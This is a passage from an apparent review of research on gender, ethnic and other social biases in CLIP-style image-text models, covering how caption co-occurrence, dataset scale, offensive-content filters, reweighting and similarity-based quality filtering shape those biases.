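They also tested two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by prompting each with "A picture of a" followed by each category and counting how many of the people in the results were women. $R^2$ was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. Both generators learned from subsets of LAION-5B, so this comparison relies on LAION-400M having a similar mix of people and words.

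The paper's main claim, that direct co-occurrence predicts 60 to 70 percent of gender bias, comes from these results. The percentage is the share of the variance across words that co-occurrence explains. At an $R^2$ of 0.64, the fitted line leaves 36 percent of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is still 60 percent of the standard deviation of the scores (the square root of 0.36 is 0.6). The line separates strongly male words from strongly female ones well, but its prediction for any single word can be far off.

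In the abstract of the version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Girrbach and colleagues write that co-occurrences "linearly" explain this share of the bias. They are using "explain" in its statistical sense, which doesn't mean that balancing the captions would remove 60 to 70 percent of the bias. If a model doubled every effect size, or moved every word the same distance towards men, $R^2$ would stay the same. It therefore can't show whether a model exaggerates the patterns in its data or leans towards one gender overall.

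Words that appear with pictures of men also appear with pictures of other things, which may contribute to the link a model learns. Captions with "sailor", for example, may go with more pictures of men, but also with more uniforms and ships, and a model could learn part of the link between "sailor" and men from the uniforms and ships. Balancing the number of men and women in pictures captioned "sailor" might then remove much less of the link than the graph suggests. Only retraining a model on altered data could show how much it removes, and Girrbach and colleagues did not retrain any models.

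Some of the remaining 30 to 40 percent probably comes from indirect co-occurrence, where a word picks up an association from other words it often appears with, and some must be error in the labels and effect sizes. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised $R^2$ by only one to three percentage points. None of the remainder is bias from outside the data, because an encoder starts with random weights and can only learn which words go with women from examples. The model's size and the training method can affect how strongly it learns a link, but the link has to come from the data.

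The fit was also weaker for a second list of words, which contained more adjectives. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that adjectives often describe things other than people. For example, a model doesn't learn to associate "rich" with men or women from an image of a rich chocolate cake. The 60 to 70 percent figure therefore applies mainly to nouns for social roles.

The result for ethnicity was inconclusive, because too few examples combined a social category with people who weren't White. If a word occurs in 100 captions and each image shows one person, only about seven people would be labeled Black at the dataset's usual proportions, and even fewer Middle Eastern. A difference of two or three images would change the share by a third or more, and the ethnicity labels are also less reliable than the gender labels. The crime words show that the data has large ethnic imbalances, but nobody has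 yet measured how closely a model's ethnic associations match those imbalances for individual words. Girrbach and colleagues suggest testing this with rebalanced data.

### Tracing stereotypes back to captions

Researchers can also start with a stereotype in a model and look for its source. For this purpose, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, compiled So-B-IT, a list of 374 words covering areas such as criminal justice, health, occupation, appearance, politics and religion. They took some words from earlier bias tests and others from GPT-3.5, keeping about 40 percent of its suggestions. They acknowledge that the list leans towards Western concerns.

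The test puts each word into a short caption, such as "a photo of a nurse", and retrieves the 100 most similar faces from FairFace, which has roughly equal numbers of each gender and ethnic group. The score is the normalised entropy of the result,

$$H=-\frac{1}{\ln m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}p_g\ln p_g,$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the 100 faces and $m$ is the number of groups. An even mix scores 1 and a single group scores 0. With 90 men and 10 women the score is about 0.47, and with 70 and 30 it is still 0.88, so the measure responds mainly to extreme results.

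Hamidieh and colleagues tested four CLIP-style models. Gender bias was clearly strongest for occupations, while racial bias was strongest for words about religion, politics and education. A model trained on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B, had the most gender bias and the least racial bias. A version of CLIP that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias had the least gender bias but the most racial bias.

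Some links appeared only when the researchers looked at gender and ethnicity together. For "homemaker", more than half of the faces that the LAION-2B model retrieved were of Indian women. A test of gender alone would have found the link to women but missed that it was mostly to Indian women.

The paper also lists the crime-related word closest to each ethnic group in this model: "psychopath" for White people, "felon" for Black people and "terrorist" for Middle Eastern people. Such a list makes every group look stereotyped, because every group has a closest word even when the association is weak. The effect sizes are more informative. They were 0.32 for "psychopath" and 0.37 for "felon", but 1.05 for "terrorist", consistent with the very large imbalance that Girrbach and colleagues found for Middle Eastern people in crime captions.

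Hamidieh and colleagues then searched LAION-400M for captions that contain an occupation and at least one gendered pronoun.

| Word | Captions found | Share with female pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| maid | 6,917 | 72.1% |
| nurse | 18,742 | 69.0% |
| housekeeper | 787 | 65.7% |
| assistant | 12,423 | 43.6% |
| farmer | 11,493 | 32.6% |
| porter | 2,784 | 32.1% |
| CEO | 11,939 | 25.8% |

The results match the model's stereotypes, but they are weaker evidence than the comparison across 2,261 words. Hamidieh and colleagues chose these occupations because the model already stereotyped them, so the table can't show whether captions for other occupations are more balanced. The pronoun in a caption may refer to someone other than the nurse or the CEO. The model was trained on LAION-2B, while the captions come from the smaller LAION-400M. Even so, the table shows that the stereotypes appear in ordinary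 captions, most of which contain no offensive language for a filter to remove.

### Model size, data size and data source

If associations come from the data, models trained on different datasets should have different biases even when their design is the same. Al Sahili and colleagues tested this with six published models. Two were OpenAI's, one with a small encoder and one with a large encoder. The other four used the same two encoder sizes but were trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B. They used each model to label photographs with words for crime, animals and personality traits.

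They define skew as the relative gap between two groups. If a model labels 12 percent of one group as criminal and 8 percent of another, the skew is 0.5. For race, they average the skew over all pairs of groups. The following table gives their results for crime labels on FairFace, a set of face photographs, and PATA, whose photographs also show people's surroundings.

| Training data | Encoder | Gender skew (FairFace / PATA) | Racial skew (FairFace / PATA) |
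|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million | Small | 1.19 / 1.09 | 1.81 / 3.59 |
| OpenAI, 400 million | Large | 0.23 / 0.20 | 5.28 / 1.54 |
| LAION, 400 million | Small | 0.45 / 1.86 | 1.64 / 0.69 |
| LAION, 400 million | Large | 2.18 / 3.10 | 2.76 / 2.18 |
| LAION, 2 billion | Small | 1.07 / 1.98 | 1.30 / 1.34 |
| LAION, 2 billion | Large | 2.65 / 1.24 | 4.02 / 4.64 |

The effect of a larger encoder depends on the data. With OpenAI's data, a larger encoder reduces gender skew by about four fifths on both tests. With LAION's data, it increases gender skew in three of four comparisons and racial skew in all four. Extra capacity seems to help a model learn both the fair and unfair patterns in its dataset.

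The paper's summary of the other two factors does not fully match its results. For crime labels at 400 million pairs, LAION's data gives more gender skew than OpenAI's in three of four comparisons and less racial skew in three of four, but the paper concludes that LAION's data gives less gender skew and more racial skew. When the LAION dataset grew to two billion pairs, 14 of the 24 scores got worse and 10 got better if the personality traits are included, although Al Sahili and colleagues write that every measure got worse.

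Some of this inconsistency probably comes from the measure. These models label only 3 to 13 percent of people as criminal, and a relative gap between small percentages is unstable. A model that gives the label to 1 percent of one group and 4 percent of another has a skew of 3, although the difference is only three people in a hundred. Each combination also has only one model, so random differences between training runs could explain some of the changes. The results support the paper's general conclusion that the source of the data matters, which agrees with Ghate and colleagues' larger comparison, but they aren't enough to rank OpenAI's data against LAION's.

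### LAION-400M against LAION-2B

Two audits compare the smaller and larger LAION datasets more closely. For *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), the researchers ran a hate-speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B. It flagged 0.298 percent of the captions in the smaller dataset and 0.344 percent in the larger one. That is 298 and 344 captions per 100,000, an increase of about 15 percent. (The paper's figure of 12 percent is a cautious estimate that allows for sampling error.)

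Birhane and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. LAION's team may have drawn on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl to reach its target size, and it used a lower cutoff for image-text similarity. LAION-2B therefore differs from the smaller dataset in content as well as size.

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) audits models using 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts, with neutral expressions, who had stated their own race and gender. The models chose among eight labels for each portrait, including "human being", "criminal", "suspicious person" and several apes. With a large encoder, changing the training data from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raised the share labelled "criminal" from 12 to 77 percent for Black men, from 2 to 71 percent for Latino men and from 8 to 61 percent for White men.

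*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier write-up of the experiment, reports that accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 percentage points between the same two datasets. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore have picked the model that classified most of the Black men as criminals.

For Black men, the rise in "criminal" came almost entirely from a 65-point fall in "suspicious person", while "human being" rose by one point. The larger dataset had changed which accusatory label the model assigned. For White women, "human being" fell by 56 points and both accusatory labels became more common. In the smaller encoders, the larger dataset had the opposite effect on "criminal", which fell by 20 points for Black men and 47 for Latino men. Birhane and colleagues warn that a different choice of labels or encoder could reverse the results. The audit is good evidence that a fivefold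 increase in data didn't get rid of degrading labels, but weaker evidence that more data generally makes them more common.

### Why more of the same data doesn't dilute bias

Enlarging a dataset does not dilute its stereotypes if the added pairs have the same mix as the originals. The training loss is an average over pairs, so the proportions in that average stay the same. Of the 18,742 "nurse" captions with pronouns in LAION-400M, about 12,900 have female pronouns and 5,800 have male ones. Five times as much data from the same source would contain about 64,700 and 29,100. The model would have far more examples of male nurses to learn from, but the female share would still be 69 percent. The larger sample would only reduce the standard error of that percentage, from about 0.34 to 0.15 percentage points.

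Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this directly in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They trained SigLIP models on 1, 10 and 100 billion pairs, sampling the two smaller datasets randomly from the largest. They gave every model the same amount of training, so a model with one billion pairs saw each of them up to 100 times. This avoids the main problem with the LAION comparison, where the mix of the data changed along with its size. The hundredfold increase had no effect on representation bias or on the association between gender and occupation.

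More data did narrow the accuracy gaps that Wang and colleagues measured between photographs from richer and poorer households, and between regions of the world. Some objects may be too rare in a billion pairs for a model to learn them well, and a larger dataset provides more examples of them even if their share stays the same. Stereotypes depend on the proportions in the data, so adding examples in the same proportions doesn't reduce them.

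This distinction also helps explain a study in which larger datasets seemed to reduce bias. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models by their accuracy on the group they handled worst. One test asked whether people in celebrity photographs had blond hair, and the hardest group was usually blond men. Models trained on more data tended to do better, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between dataset size and worst-group accuracy. Hair colour has a right answer, which a model can learn from more pictures of blond men, whereas the portrait test had none because no photograph gave any evidence that the person was a criminal.

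More data may bring a model's associations closer to people's. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied the character judgements that CLIP models make from faces. They found that the larger a model's training dataset, the more closely its biases resembled human biases in structure.

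## Removing offensive and stereotyped content

Adding data from the same source doesn't weaken a stereotype, so a developer who wants to weaken it has to change which examples the model learns from. The obvious first step is to remove openly offensive examples. If a picture of a woman has a degrading caption, deleting the pair stops training from pulling the image and caption embeddings together.

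Developers routinely remove offensive and stereotyped content from image-text training data. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* lists removing potentially malicious content among the typical steps in building a CLIP-style dataset. There is far less evidence about how this filtering changes the trained model.

### How content filters choose pairs

The simplest filter blocks whole websites. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), a paper on text data, notes that this can remove a lot of pornography but doesn't directly address other offensive material. Hateful captions can appear on news sites or in shop listings, and blocking a site also removes its harmless pages.

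A word-list filter removes any image-text pair whose caption contains a listed word. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) tested two existing lists on English web text from Common Crawl. The most frequent matches were sexual words such as "porn" and "nude" for one list, and included "slave", "blacks" and "married to" for the other. Applied to captions, the second list would remove a wedding photograph described as showing one person "married to" another. Both lists also miss insults that contain none of the listed words.

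A toxicity classifier scores the text as a whole, so it doesn't depend on a fixed word list, but classifiers differ widely in what they flag. On the same sample of web text, Google's Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a classifier from the makers of the Dolma text dataset flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that the Dolma classifier did.

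Other classifiers use the image. Schuhmann and colleagues report that an early classifier for LAION-5B caught 96.45 percent of sexual images and wrongly flagged 7.96 percent of the rest. (LAION later switched to a small network on top of OpenAI's CLIP.) Because most web images aren't sexual, a filter with these error rates can remove more images by mistake than correctly. If 3,000 of 100,000 images were sexual, the early classifier would catch about 2,894 of them and wrongly flag about 7,721 others, so nearly three quarters of the removed images would not be sexual. LAION also counted a category called "sexy" as unsafe, which probably includes many legal pictures of women in swimwear or underwear.

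Image and caption filters overlap little. Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, filtered 558,000 pairs from the training data of LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images. An image classifier called LlavaGuard flagged 7,600 images, and a language model that reviewed its output kept 7,111 of those flags. Toxic-BERT, a text classifier, flagged 892 captions. Together they flagged 7,531 pairs, or 1.3 percent of the dataset, and 472 pairs failed both checks. The caption filter alone would have missed 88 percent of these pairs, while the image filter alone would have left in 420 captions that Toxic-BERT flagged. Nobody has checked by hand how many of these removals were correct.

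LlavaGuard checks for nine kinds of content, including hate, violence, nudity and self-harm. An ordinary photograph of a female nurse fits none of them, so a filter like this leaves most stereotyped image-text pairs in the training data.

Some developers also remove names. Google's Conceptual 12M dataset replaces people's names in captions with a placeholder. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) gives one reason to do so. The researchers started from a text prompt and adjusted an image until CLIP scored it as a good match. When the prompt was a celebrity's name, some of the images made with OpenAI's CLIP set off a detector for sexual content. A model trained on LAION-2B produced notably fewer such images. Filtering probably doesn't explain the difference, because LAION had left most sexual images in its data.

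Removing names can break the link between a particular person and pornography. It does little to weaken links between groups and concepts, because the person's apparent gender and ethnicity are still visible in the image. It also makes the model worse at recognising public figures, an ability that some applications need.

### The 2021 audit of LAION-400M

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M soon after its release. They first used LAION's own search page to look up words unrelated to sex. "Asian", "Nigerian", "Latina", "aunty" and even "big" and "small" returned images from pornographic websites, and some searches returned images of rape.

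The search page ranked images with CLIP, so the fault could have been in the search model rather than the dataset. To rule this out, the team searched the captions directly for "desi" (a word for people and things from South Asia), "nun" and "Latina". They then counted how many of these pairs also had one of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex" and "hot", in the caption or the web address. LAION had flagged whether each image was "not safe for work" (NSFW), so the team could compare their counts with those flags.

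| Word in the caption | Pairs | With a listed term | Of those, flagged NSFW by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 (1.4%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.5%) | 273 (9.9%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 (8.6%) |

These counts are rough, and Birhane and colleagues say that a serious filter needs something more sophisticated than string matching. If their check matched parts of words, "hot" would also have matched every "photo" and "hotel", and "photo" is common in image URLs. LAION's flag marked 9,327 of the 11,782 "desi" pairs as unlikely to be sexual, and some of those ratings may have been right. The flag was also based only on the image. Birhane and colleagues found many harmless pictures with obscene captions, and even a perfectly accurate image-only filter will keep these pairs.

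Even so, the audit exposed a problem that an overall percentage doesn't show. LAION had estimated that less than 1 percent of the dataset was NSFW. That can be true even if a third of the "desi" pairs are pornographic, because they make up less than a hundredth of a percent of the 414 million pairs. But a CLIP-style model learns what "desi" looks like mainly from captions that contain the word. If a third of those come with pornography, the model will strongly associate the word with pornography, even if the rest of the dataset is clean.

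The team also gave examples of how LAION's similarity cutoff could favour offensive captions. For a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins, OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity of 0.28 to a caption that described her as an astronaut and 0.31 to one that described her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit. With a cutoff of 0.3, LAION would have kept only the housewife caption. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Collins is smiling in an orange jumpsuit and the astronaut caption mentions neither detail. Still, it shows that a filter based on an existing model can reject a true caption and keep a demeaning one.

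### What LAION removed later

LAION's next dataset, LAION-2B, has a continuous NSFW score for each image instead of one of three labels, and LAION suggested a cutoff of 0.5. *Into the LAIONs Den* tested how filtering at that cutoff affects captions and found that it removed some of the hateful, aggressive and targeted text. Much of this text accompanies images that aren't sexual, so those pairs remained. The paper recommends filtering images and text together.

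LAION let users decide whether to filter out the tagged images, so a model trained on the full dataset still learned from them. In December 2023, after researchers at Stanford found links to suspected child sexual abuse images, LAION withdrew LAION-5B. The version it released in August 2024 omits 2,236 such links. The reasons for removing them were compelling, but removing so few pairs from more than five billion can't noticeably change how a model represents men and women in general.

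### Models trained with and without the content

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the same CLIP-style model with and without socially biased content and compared the two versions' accuracy and associations. Kanjula and colleagues published their cleaned dataset but trained no model on it. Training LLaVA on it wouldn't show how filtering changes what CLIP learns, because LLaVA's CLIP encoder has already learned its associations from other data.

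Comparing published models, such as the 131 that Ghate and colleagues tested, can't isolate the effect of filtering, because the models' datasets also differ in source and size. DataComp's fixed pool would suit a controlled test better, although its makers had already filtered it for sexual content and missed some explicit images.

The closest recent experiment is on text. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small language models on about 100 million words. Training one takes about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older, widely studied language model, so the team could train several from scratch on altered data. To measure bias, they counted how often a model rated a stereotyped sentence as more likely than a matching one that reversed the stereotype.

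Classifiers marked 3.12 percent of the sentences in this corpus as toxic. Removing them reduced the model's bias and slightly hurt its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences from another copy of the corpus reduced bias less.

That control matters because better language models tend to be more biased on these tests. Trhlik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between performance and bias across nine small models, and 0.75 across 16 standard models. A filter could therefore lower the bias score just by making the model worse. Removing harmless sentences had a smaller effect, so at least some of the improvement must have come from removing the toxic content itself.

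The result may not carry over to CLIP-style models. A toxic sentence usually names the group it insults, so deleting the sentence removes an explicit link between the group and the insult. In image-text data, the group is often shown in the image but not named in the caption, so a filter that reads only captions can miss the link.

The effect of content filtering on a CLIP-style model probably varies widely from word to word. If a filter removed a third of all image-text pairs with "desi" in the caption, the model would learn a very different meaning for the word. The same filter would remove few captions about nurses or farmers, so those associations should stay about the same, and an occupation benchmark would miss most of the change. Testing this would require training three models from the same pool: one on all the data, one with the flagged pairs removed, and one with the same number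 of pairs removed at random.

### How a filter can add bias

The best controlled comparison for image-text data involves image generators. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (June 2022) describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from DALL·E 2's training data. It trained classifiers to find such images and tuned them to miss very few, accepting that they would also flag many harmless ones. The filtering removed about 5 percent of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's content policy.

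To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered dataset. The filtered model generally produced less explicit material when asked for it, but it also had a stronger gender bias. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, while the filtered model generated men almost every time.

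OpenAI then compared word frequencies in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14 percent and that of "man" by 6 percent. These word counts give only a rough idea of the change in the images themselves. If images were lost at the same rates, a dataset with 50 images of women and 50 of men would keep 43 and 47, and women's share would fall from 50 to 47.8 percent.

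OpenAI suggests two reasons for the difference. Women may appear in sexualised images more often than men do, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more images of women. The classifiers may also be biased, wrongly flagging harmless images of women more often than those of men.

Filtering out offensive content can reduce one kind of bias and increase another. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of women, 140 of them sexual, and 1,000 of men, 60 of them sexual. The association bias for sexual content is 0.14 − 0.06, or 0.08. A perfect filter removes all the sexual images, which brings this bias to zero. But that leaves 860 images of women and 940 of men, so representation bias, measured against an even split, rises from zero to 0.022. If the filter removes harmless images of women instead, representation gets worse and the sexual association doesn't improve.

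A shift of about two percentage points seems too small to explain why the results for "a ceo" were almost exclusively male. In LAION-400M, 25.8 percent of the CEO captions with gendered pronouns have female ones. Removing 14 percent of those and 6 percent of the male ones would lower the female share to 24.1 percent. Perhaps OpenAI's filters removed a much larger share of women from business photographs than from the data as a whole, or perhaps the generator amplified a small change. The results may also be partly due to chance, since OpenAI gave no image counts for this prompt and trained only one model on each dataset.

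Text filters show the same tendency. Stranisci and Hardmeier searched web text for people's names, matched them to a database listing each person's gender and origin, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. All five filters they tested, a mix of word lists and toxicity classifiers, removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. The list that mostly catches sexual words removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men.

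Among Western women, the filters removed mentions of pornographic actors more than any other occupation, although it wasn't one of the group's five most common occupations overall. For men, the occupations in the removed mentions were similar to those in the full sample. This fits OpenAI's first explanation, since the filters were largely removing sexual content, as intended.

The harshest of these filters lowered women's share of all mentions only slightly, from 21.5 percent to 21.2 percent. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people well known enough to be in the database, so their figures don't cover ordinary people or mentions of whole groups.

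### Reweighting what remains

OpenAI's answer was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, showing it equal numbers of each. The weight of an image $x$ is then

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}=\frac{p_{\text{unfiltered}}(x)}{p_{\text{filtered}}(x)}.$$

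Here $P$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the image came from a given dataset, and $p$ is how common images like $x$ are in each dataset. The two fractions are equal because the classifier is trained on equal numbers of images from both datasets. An image with a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

OpenAI illustrates reweighting with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 75 percent of the dogs and 50 percent of the cats, which leaves one third dogs and two thirds cats. The formula gives each remaining dog a weight of (1/2)/(1/3), or 1.5, and each remaining cat a weight of (1/2)/(2/3), or 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, so the two classes again have equal total weight.

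The classifier has to be fairly weak for this to work. It is meant to detect that a broad category, such as images of women, has become rarer, but a powerful classifier could learn exactly which images the filter removes. OpenAI therefore used a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of a small CLIP model.

After reweighting, the 14 percent drop for "woman" shrank to 1 percent, and the 6 percent drop for "man" became a rise of 1 percent. Starting from an even split between women and men, these changes would leave women at 49.5 percent. OpenAI also continued training the filtered model with the new weights, and it then behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples OpenAI had found earlier.

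In principle, reweighting restores the number of women without bringing back the sexual images. But OpenAI was only trying to undo the bias that filtering had added. The unfiltered model already drew mostly male CEOs, so even a perfect correction would return to mostly male CEOs. Reweighting also can't restore a kind of image that the filter has removed completely, and if only a few such images remain, the model trains on the same few people repeatedly.

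For DALL·E 3, released in 2023, OpenAI made the filters themselves less selective. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women. The DALL·E 2 filters had removed so many harmless images that loosening them could restore pictures of women without necessarily restoring pornography.

### Whether a model needs harmful examples

Some researchers worry that a model that has never seen harmful content won't recognise it. This matters for CLIP-style models because developers use them to find such content. LAION, for example, built its later sexual-content classifier on OpenAI's CLIP. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compared images with a collection of known harmful ones and found that an ordinary CLIP model detected 99.1 percent of the unsafe images.

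OpenAI's CLIP was probably trained on offensive material. Birhane and colleagues cite, among other signs, a unit in one of OpenAI's CLIP models that seems to respond to pornography. CLIP's ability to detect such material may depend partly on having trained on it, but nobody seems to have tested this by training a CLIP-style model without it.

The evidence that removing offensive content can make a model worse comes from text models. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite work by Longpre and colleagues, who found that removing toxic text from a language model's training data made the model worse at classifying toxicity. This is a problem for a company that wants to use the model for moderation, but it may not matter to one that wants to search a furniture catalogue.

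A developer could still teach the model about harmful content after training it on filtered data. OpenAI said it filtered DALL·E 2's data so strictly because it can always train a model further on new material, but making a model forget something is much harder. The developer could also keep two versions, a filtered encoder for general use and a copy with extra training for moderation. Both options assume that the later training fully makes up for what the encoder missed, which the text result doesn't test.

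A separate classifier can also find offensive images. OpenAI started each of its classifiers with only a few hundred positive and negative examples. It then had people label images that the classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless, and searched the dataset for images similar to ones the classifier had missed. Someone still has to look at the harmful images, and Birhane and colleagues describe discomfort, nausea and headaches from going through LAION-400M.

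How much harmful content a model needs in its training data also depends on the kind of harm. To recognise nudity, a model needs pictures of naked people, but not captions that tie nudity to South Asian or Latina women. A developer could keep some explicit images with plain captions, spread evenly across groups, and drop the rest. Hateful memes are harder to handle. A harmless picture of a person and a harmless sentence about an animal can form an insult when someone combines them, and a model can recognise that insult only if it has learned the association the developer is trying to remove.

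## Quality filters and deduplication: who gets removed

Quality filters discard far more data than content filters. OpenAI's filters for violent and sexual images removed about 5 percent of DALL·E 2's training data, while LAION's similarity cutoff removed about 90 percent of its candidates. Although developers don't use quality filters to change how a dataset represents people, a filter that discards most of the data can noticeably change the mix of people that remains if it keeps one group's pictures even slightly more often than another's. Deduplication can have the same effect if the software treats photographs of different people as copies.

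### Similarity scores and filtering networks

To filter by CLIP score, a developer runs each image and its caption through an existing CLIP model, computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and discards every pair below a chosen threshold. LAION used fixed thresholds of about 0.3. DataComp's standard version keeps the top 30 percent of CommonPool, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.281 with a small OpenAI encoder and 0.243 with a larger one. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model produced the scores.

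Similarity filtering greatly improves accuracy. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on data from a pool of 128 million web pairs, with a fixed amount of computing. The model labelled 17.6 percent of ImageNet's photographs correctly without filtering and 28.9 percent with similarity filtering. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) tested a score based on how informative each caption is and found that this score alone didn't beat plain similarity.

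A data filtering network is a model trained to choose training data. Fang and colleagues started with the weights of OpenAI's CLIP and trained it further on 357 million pairs whose captions people had verified. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet and two collections of captioned photographs. They used this network to score all 12.8 billion pairs in CommonPool and kept the top 15 percent, which they call DFN-2B. A large CLIP model trained on DFN-2B reached 81.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.2 percent for DataComp-1B and 73.1 percent for LAION-2B.

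A more accurate model isn't necessarily a better filter. Fang and colleagues found that a model with ImageNet accuracy about 30 percent below that of OpenAI's models selected equally useful data. The quality of the filter's training data mattered more. When they replaced a small part of a clean set of 10 million pairs with unfiltered web data, the filter model's accuracy fell only gradually, but its usefulness as a filter dropped at once. Which pairs pass a filter therefore depends heavily on the examples its developers chose to train it on.

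### How a filter passes on its biases

A similarity score reflects both how well a caption describes an image and the associations the filter model has learned. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 accurate captions with the word "nurse", 700 for pictures of women and 300 for pictures of men. If the filter model places "nurse" closer to pictures of women, 40 percent of the women's pairs might pass the threshold but only 30 percent of the men's. That leaves 280 pairs with women and 90 with men, so the female share rises from 70 to 76 percent. A new model trained on these pairs learns a stronger stereotype than the unfiltered data contained.

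Filtering by CLIP score also tends to select typical examples. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) applied it to synthetic images of ten everyday categories, such as cats and trucks. The selected images were closer to typical real photographs than to unusual ones, as measured with each of three encoders. A male nurse may be unusual in the same sense, but the experiment didn't include people.

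Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, point out that a dataset chosen by a pretrained model reflects that model's limitations and biases. OpenAI's CLIP, for example, is worse at finding images of recent events. Their method needs no pretrained filter. They train a CLIP model on all the data for a while, use it to select the best-matching 30 or 40 percent of image-text pairs, and continue training on a mix in which those pairs have double weight. They repeat the selection with the improved model. The other pairs stay in the mix, so the model can still learn from an unusual example that scores badly early on. On DataComp's smallest pool, this gave better accuracy than filtering with OpenAI's CLIP. They didn't test for social bias, and a model that selects its own data could still reinforce its own stereotypes.

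### Who passes the filter in CommonPool

For *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues measured which groups a standard CLIP filter removes. They took the 12.8 million pairs in CommonPool's smallest version, scored them with OpenAI's larger encoder, and kept the 3.84 million pairs that scored above 0.243. They then compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept. Because CommonPool doesn't record who is in its images, they inferred group membership from caption words, face-analysis software, and the websites the pairs came from.

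Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. By comparison, 61 percent of captions with "woman" or "women" passed. A photograph rarely shows anyone's sexual orientation, so a caption that mentions it may match the image less well. The filter model's associations could also be responsible, and pass rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

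To study gender and age, the team ran 100,000 images through Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, and examined about 11,000 that showed exactly one face. Before filtering, 42.1 percent more images were classified as male than as female. The male images passed the filter at a rate 3.8 percentage points higher, which widened the surplus to 63.9 percent and lowered the female share from about 41 to 38 percent. The filter thus removed more of a group that was already underrepresented, which Hong and colleagues call "exclusion amplification."

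The gender gap reversed with age. Among people who looked younger than 20, images of girls and women were more common than those of boys and men and more likely to pass the filter. Above that age, images of men were more common and more likely to pass. Older women and younger men therefore lost the most, which an overall comparison of men and women would not show.

The team checked the gender result with a second method, which grouped faces by their similarity in CLIP's embedding space to portraits of people who had stated their gender and race. The pass rates were 25 percent for women and 28 percent for men, a smaller gap in the same direction. For race, the results don't fit exclusion amplification. White people were the largest group, with 66.8 percent of the images, but Black and Latino people had higher pass rates than white people, and only Asian people had a lower one. These groups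 also depend on how CLIP represents faces, so they may not match how the people would describe themselves.

The filter also changed how often certain words appeared alongside words for men and women. Hong and colleagues found that captions containing "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed more often when they also contained words for women, while those containing "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often with words for men. This is the association bias in the nurse example. The evidence is only suggestive, because the team listed only the common words with the largest gaps, and some occurred in little more than 100 captions.

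The largest measured difference was in language. English captions made up 35.5 percent of a random sample, and 48 percent of them passed the filter. Since the overall pass rate was 30 percent, the English share must have risen to about 57 percent, and only about a fifth of all other captions passed. OpenAI trained CLIP on English text, so it can't score most other languages properly. The filter also favoured Western sources, which the team identified by website country domain or server location. This regional difference was smaller among English captions and sometimes absent, so language explains much of it, but not all.

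These pass rates could reflect differences in caption quality rather than the filter model's bias against a group, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any website category, 20 percentage points above the next, probably because they need accurate descriptions to sell their pictures. A group that appears more often on such sites would pass more often under any filter that rewards good captions. The explanation doesn't change the mix of people in the filtered data, but it affects the remedy, since replacing OpenAI's CLIP with a fairer model wouldn't fix a difference in the captions.

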